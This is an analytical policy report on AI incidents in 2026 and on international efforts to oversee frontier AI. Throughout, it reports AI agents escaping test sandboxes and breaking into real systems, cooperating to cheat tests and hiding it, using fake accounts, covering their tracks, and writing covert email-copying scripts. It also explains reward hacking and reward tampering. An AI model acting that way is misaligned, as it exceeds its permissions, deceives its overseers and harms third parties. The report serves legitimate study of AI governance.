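| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute | In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide its tracks |
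| 5 August | Meta | A model breached another company's systems during a test by an outside firm |
| September | OpenAI | Six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour |
| 18 November | OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them |

The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The pause meant giving up a lot, so OpenAI's managers presumably doubted they could contain the models.

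However, in its September 2026 system card, a document about a model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The rating is a developer's judgement of its own product, but Anthropic made it after disclosing its own incidents.

OpenAI had asked its models to hack, and it described what they did as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, so an agent with an ordinary job might never behave like this. However, Anadolu also describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a busy Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place to move him up the waiting list.

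The events of 2026 meet this condition as the Advisory Body worded it. The wording required only the prospect of an uncontrollable or uncontainable system, and several companies' agents have now left the environments meant to contain them. It was loose enough that governments could have argued the same in 2024, though with much less evidence. The Hugging Face attack would not have met a stricter condition that required an actual system its operators had tried and failed to stop.

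A graded scale would have made this easier to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep AI under control). It also lists warning signs and compares them with documented cases. Using this scale, officials could still disagree about whether the July attack was a 2 or a 3, but they would not have to argue about what "prospect" means.

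### Traceability

When Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but did not know which AI model was involved. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes the company's account of an autonomous agent framework that carried out many thousands of actions across numerous short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own five days after Hugging Face's report, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

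News of another incident took longer to reach the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

If a treaty had required developers to report serious incidents within three days of detecting them, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would have met the deadline. It came two days after the company noticed suspicious activity. The report to Australia would have been late, unless OpenAI had discovered the access only that week.

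Still, investigators eventually knew which company's model was responsible for every incident in the table. But developers and a government testing institute disclosed these incidents, and they could do so because they had run or tested the models themselves. Nobody would report an untraceable agent as their own, and its victims might blame a human hacker. A list of disclosed incidents will therefore contain few untraceable systems, however many exist.

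The Hugging Face case also depended on OpenAI having records to search and being willing to publish what it found. A criminal gang running an open-source model would have no reason to keep records or publish findings. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its agents soon. The UK institute's most serious case is also a warning, because the model used accounts that imitated real people and tried to hide what it had done.

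On the public evidence, nobody has yet deployed an AI system that investigators could not trace, so the 2026 incidents did not meet this condition. The July agents were in a test, which most people would not call deployment. But if they had belonged to someone who wanted to stay hidden, Hugging Face might still not know who had attacked it.

### Signs of superintelligence

The Advisory Body did not define superintelligence. One plausible sign of it is AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because each model could then help build a better one. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned in a September 2026 paper about how fast AI could advance, but their warning is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Anthropic, which can observe its own researchers, has found no sustained doubling in the pace of their work.

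That finding is compatible with a large effect. If AI made research 50 per cent faster, a twelve-month project would take eight months, compared with six if the speed doubled. A government worried about superintelligence could emphasise the four months saved, and a more relaxed one could point out that speed had not doubled, without either misreading the Advisory Body's condition.

The condition's wording makes it impossible to decide whether the events of 2026 met it. Anyone writing a law would face the same problem. According to 80,000 Hours, Senator Bernie Sanders has written a bill to "ban superintelligence", and a court applying such a ban would need to know what it covered.

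The Advisory Body also gave a more general test, which was whether the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They have become more serious, at least in that AI agents now break into real companies without anyone telling them to. They are also fairly concentrated for now, since the disclosed break-ins involved models from three American developers. If open-source models catch up, an agency that could have inspected three companies in 2026 would have to deal with thousands of users.

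### What an agency could have done in July

An agency would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. By the interim report's estimate, it would not have opened until September 2027, even if governments had started building it when the final report came out.

An international agency's inspectors might not have noticed anything either. Most agency designs from frontier-risk advocates focus on large training runs, but these agents were taking a test that OpenAI had planned to run on its own computers. An inspector could have counted every chip and checked every declared training run without learning that the agents were about to get out.

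Simpler checks might have helped more. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Scientific Panel's conclusion that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed together. A competent auditor could examine all four without seeing a model's internals, which companies most want to keep secret. Saxe, an expert Scientific American interviewed, thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

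There is also a good case for sharing incident reports. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and disclosed its three escapes only after the attack on Hugging Face became public. If an international body had collected such reports from May, when OpenAI's agents began misbehaving, other developers might have checked their tests sooner, though OpenAI would first have had to notice the problem.

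For this kind of incident, air-crash investigators may be a better model than nuclear inspectors. They arrive after something has gone wrong, have a right to the records, and publish what they find so other airlines can avoid the same mistake.

### The Scientific Panel's first brief

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, exactly two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, which was quick for a body of 40 volunteer experts. In July, its co-chair Maria Ressa had said "control is not guaranteed" when summarising the Panel's preliminary report, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The September brief applied that general warning to one case.

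The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition is more useful than the Advisory Body's condition because the word "reliably" extends it to a system that engineers can stop only if they happen to notice it in time.

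Bengio, the other co-chair, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could happen when a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He said all three conditions were present that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

The Panel separates misalignment from ordinary mistakes. Suppose an accounting program reports the wrong profit because it misread an invoice. A more capable program would probably read the invoice correctly. But if the program has learned to make the accounts look balanced whether or not they are, a more capable version may hide the missing money better. The Panel classes the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as misalignment because they worked together to cheat on the test and conceal it, which their developers had not asked them to do.

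Training can produce such goals by accident. Developers score a model's work and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model asked to write a program may learn to produce one that handles only the examples in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. If it changes the file where the test records its score, that is reward tampering. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives both as ways training can lead to misaligned behaviour.

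The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards in general were not improving as fast as capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, better security will help only until agents understand it well enough to get around it. The Panel therefore concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, even today.

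The experts were cautious about drawing conclusions from one incident. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, but they did not take that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. In keeping with the Panel's "non-prescriptive" mandate, they made no recommendations and instead described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

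Two of the Panel's findings support some kind of international institution. The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is an argument for collecting reports in one place. It also suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security, the principle that states treat a threat to one as a concern for all. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* overstated this suggestion as a claim that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a matter of corporate governance.

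The brief is good evidence that the network can assess a danger quickly when the relevant information is public. The Panel had METR's independent investigation and disclosures from both companies. If OpenAI had kept quiet and refused to admit investigators, the Panel would have had no right to its records. A quick assessment also has limited value because the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027, about eight months after the brief and ten after OpenAI's admission.

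### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day the Panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters. The full text, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently escaped testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

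The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get expertise and trusted evaluations. They also ask UN Member States to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

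The call is cautiously worded. Governments would "explore" an institution, which could mean anything from drafting a treaty to commissioning a study. The institution would "enable" verification but might not carry it out itself. It could send inspectors, or it could equally write the tests, approve the laboratories that run them, or develop equipment for governments to use on one another.

The request to convene states is more original. The Advisory Body's conditions obliged nobody to act, but under the Call, crossing a threshold would at least lead to a meeting. For example, governments might set the threshold at an AI system that could complete a month of expert hacking work without help. Once an approved laboratory reported such a system, the institution would convene governments, which could then agree on restrictions or leave without agreeing on any.

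However, the signatories did not propose any thresholds, and the Call is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The table compares the Call's requests with the six functions the Advisory Body listed for a possible agency.

| Possible function of an agency (2024) | What the Call asks for (2026) |
|---|---|
| Set safety standards and norms | A task for the institution |
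| Monitor dangerous AI systems | Implied, because someone must notice when a model crosses a threshold |
| Receive and investigate incident reports | Governments share reports, with no mention of international investigators |
| Verify compliance | The institution would "enable" this |
| Coordinate accountability and emergency responses | The institution would convene states |
| Promote peaceful cooperation | Governments and regional bodies ensure access to expertise and evaluation |

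Neither list includes enforcement. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The comparison fits the lack of enforcement, but it fits less well on inspections, which the IAEA carries out itself.

The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The 20 countries make up about a tenth of the UN's members, and the Call remained open to more signatories.

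This is a change from July, when the EU asked at the first Dialogue for a shared commitment to a principle. Eleven weeks later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a request to explore creating an institution. Kenya and South Africa also signed, although the Group of 77, to which both belong, had asked the Dialogue to move on from building institutions. The Call's promise not to widen the gap in access to AI probably made it easier for them to sign.

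The missing countries matter more than the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia were all absent at the launch, so none of the Security Council's five permanent members signed. Rishi Sunak had supported the idea of an AI watchdog in 2023 as British prime minister, and a French national commission had recommended a World AI Organization, but neither country's current leader signed the Call.

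The United States and China also have roughly 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so the signatory countries together have at most the other tenth. They could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, but they could not send anyone into the data centres where companies build most frontier models.

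Some critics would prefer governments to enforce existing laws. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He says a world agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

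Spielkamp is right that prosecution would be faster. A prosecutor does not need a new treaty to investigate a break-in, and any board would take a fine of several billion seriously. But prosecution would work mainly in the few countries that have both strong laws and power over the companies. Kenya, for example, could hardly imprison the head of an American laboratory. Prosecution also comes after the damage, though the threat might make developers more careful with their tests.

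### What the United States, China and the companies did

On 23 September, two days after the Call launched, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. They warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. When Jack Clark of Anthropic addressed the Council in July 2023, his main complaint was that nobody had good tests for dangerous capabilities, but by 2026 companies had tests difficult enough that their models broke out of them.

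The Council would be the natural place to enforce an AI treaty, but none of the five members with a veto had signed the Call. Among company leaders, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had called for AI development to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

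The US government preferred a domestic arrangement. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives who signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. By agreeing to an external auditor, the companies showed that American firms can accept outside verification in principle. But because the accord is voluntary, the auditor has little protection if a company no longer wants to be checked.

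After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The incident channel could be valuable. Suppose agents from an American company's test broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. If the company took five days to identify the agents as its own, as it did after Hugging Face's report, Chinese officials might spend those days preparing a response to what looked like an attack by the United States. A phone call could delay that response. The channel is close to the emergency line that the Advisory Body could have recommended in 2024 without a treaty, but it includes only two countries.

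The arrangement does not replace verification, because each government can decide what to tell the other and neither has offered to let anyone check. It also leaves out countries such as Australia. An American company's agent had reached Australian Medicare files, and the Australian government had to wait to hear about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call.

### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

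Guterres became more outspoken about the dangers of AI as his term neared its end. When he launched the Advisory Body in October 2023, he did not want to go into "doomsday scenarios". On 16 September 2026 he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

He welcomed the Call for Control five days later. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that he "urged" Member States to explore creating an institution. But in his post on X, which Asianet Newsable quotes, he praised the Finnish and Norwegian leaders and described what their Call asked for, but did not make the request himself. In June 2023, journalists had similarly reported his careful answer about an IAEA-style agency as support for a watchdog.

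He made his own request on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, asking Member States to agree within a year on an international framework for managing the risks of AI. He wanted it to be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and backed by "independent and credible oversight". Countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

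In June 2023 Guterres had suggested an agency inspired by the IAEA, but said little about what it should check and nothing about when it should open. In 2026 he asked for testing and independent oversight by a particular date, without naming an institution. National institutes, accredited auditors or a new agency could all provide the oversight. He was now settling the functions first, as the Advisory Body had, but his request centred on one of the hard functions.

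He also seems to have changed his mind about fixed rules. In 2023 he mostly preferred soft law because the technology changed so quickly. The new framework's "principles-based" design may be his answer to that problem. A principle such as "test every agent in isolation before connecting it to the internet" will stay useful longer than a limit on computing power, though inspectors would need more detail to decide whether a company had complied.

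The Advisory Body had supported the goal of a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and 120 Member States wanted one. In an article of 11 November 2026, Hickok and colleagues wrote that government experts were still advancing discussions towards it. AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation of AI as a whole "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

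Guterres is due to hand over to a new Secretary-General at the start of 2027. Four candidates had begun campaigning publicly in April, but governments had not chosen a successor when Guterres spoke in Barbados. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

Like Guterres, the next Secretary-General cannot create an agency, but he or she could commission the costed design that the Advisory Body never produced. Two obvious occasions to present it would be the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, where governments must look for common priorities, and the General Assembly session that begins that September, when they will review the Global Digital Compact. That session opens two months before Guterres's deadline.
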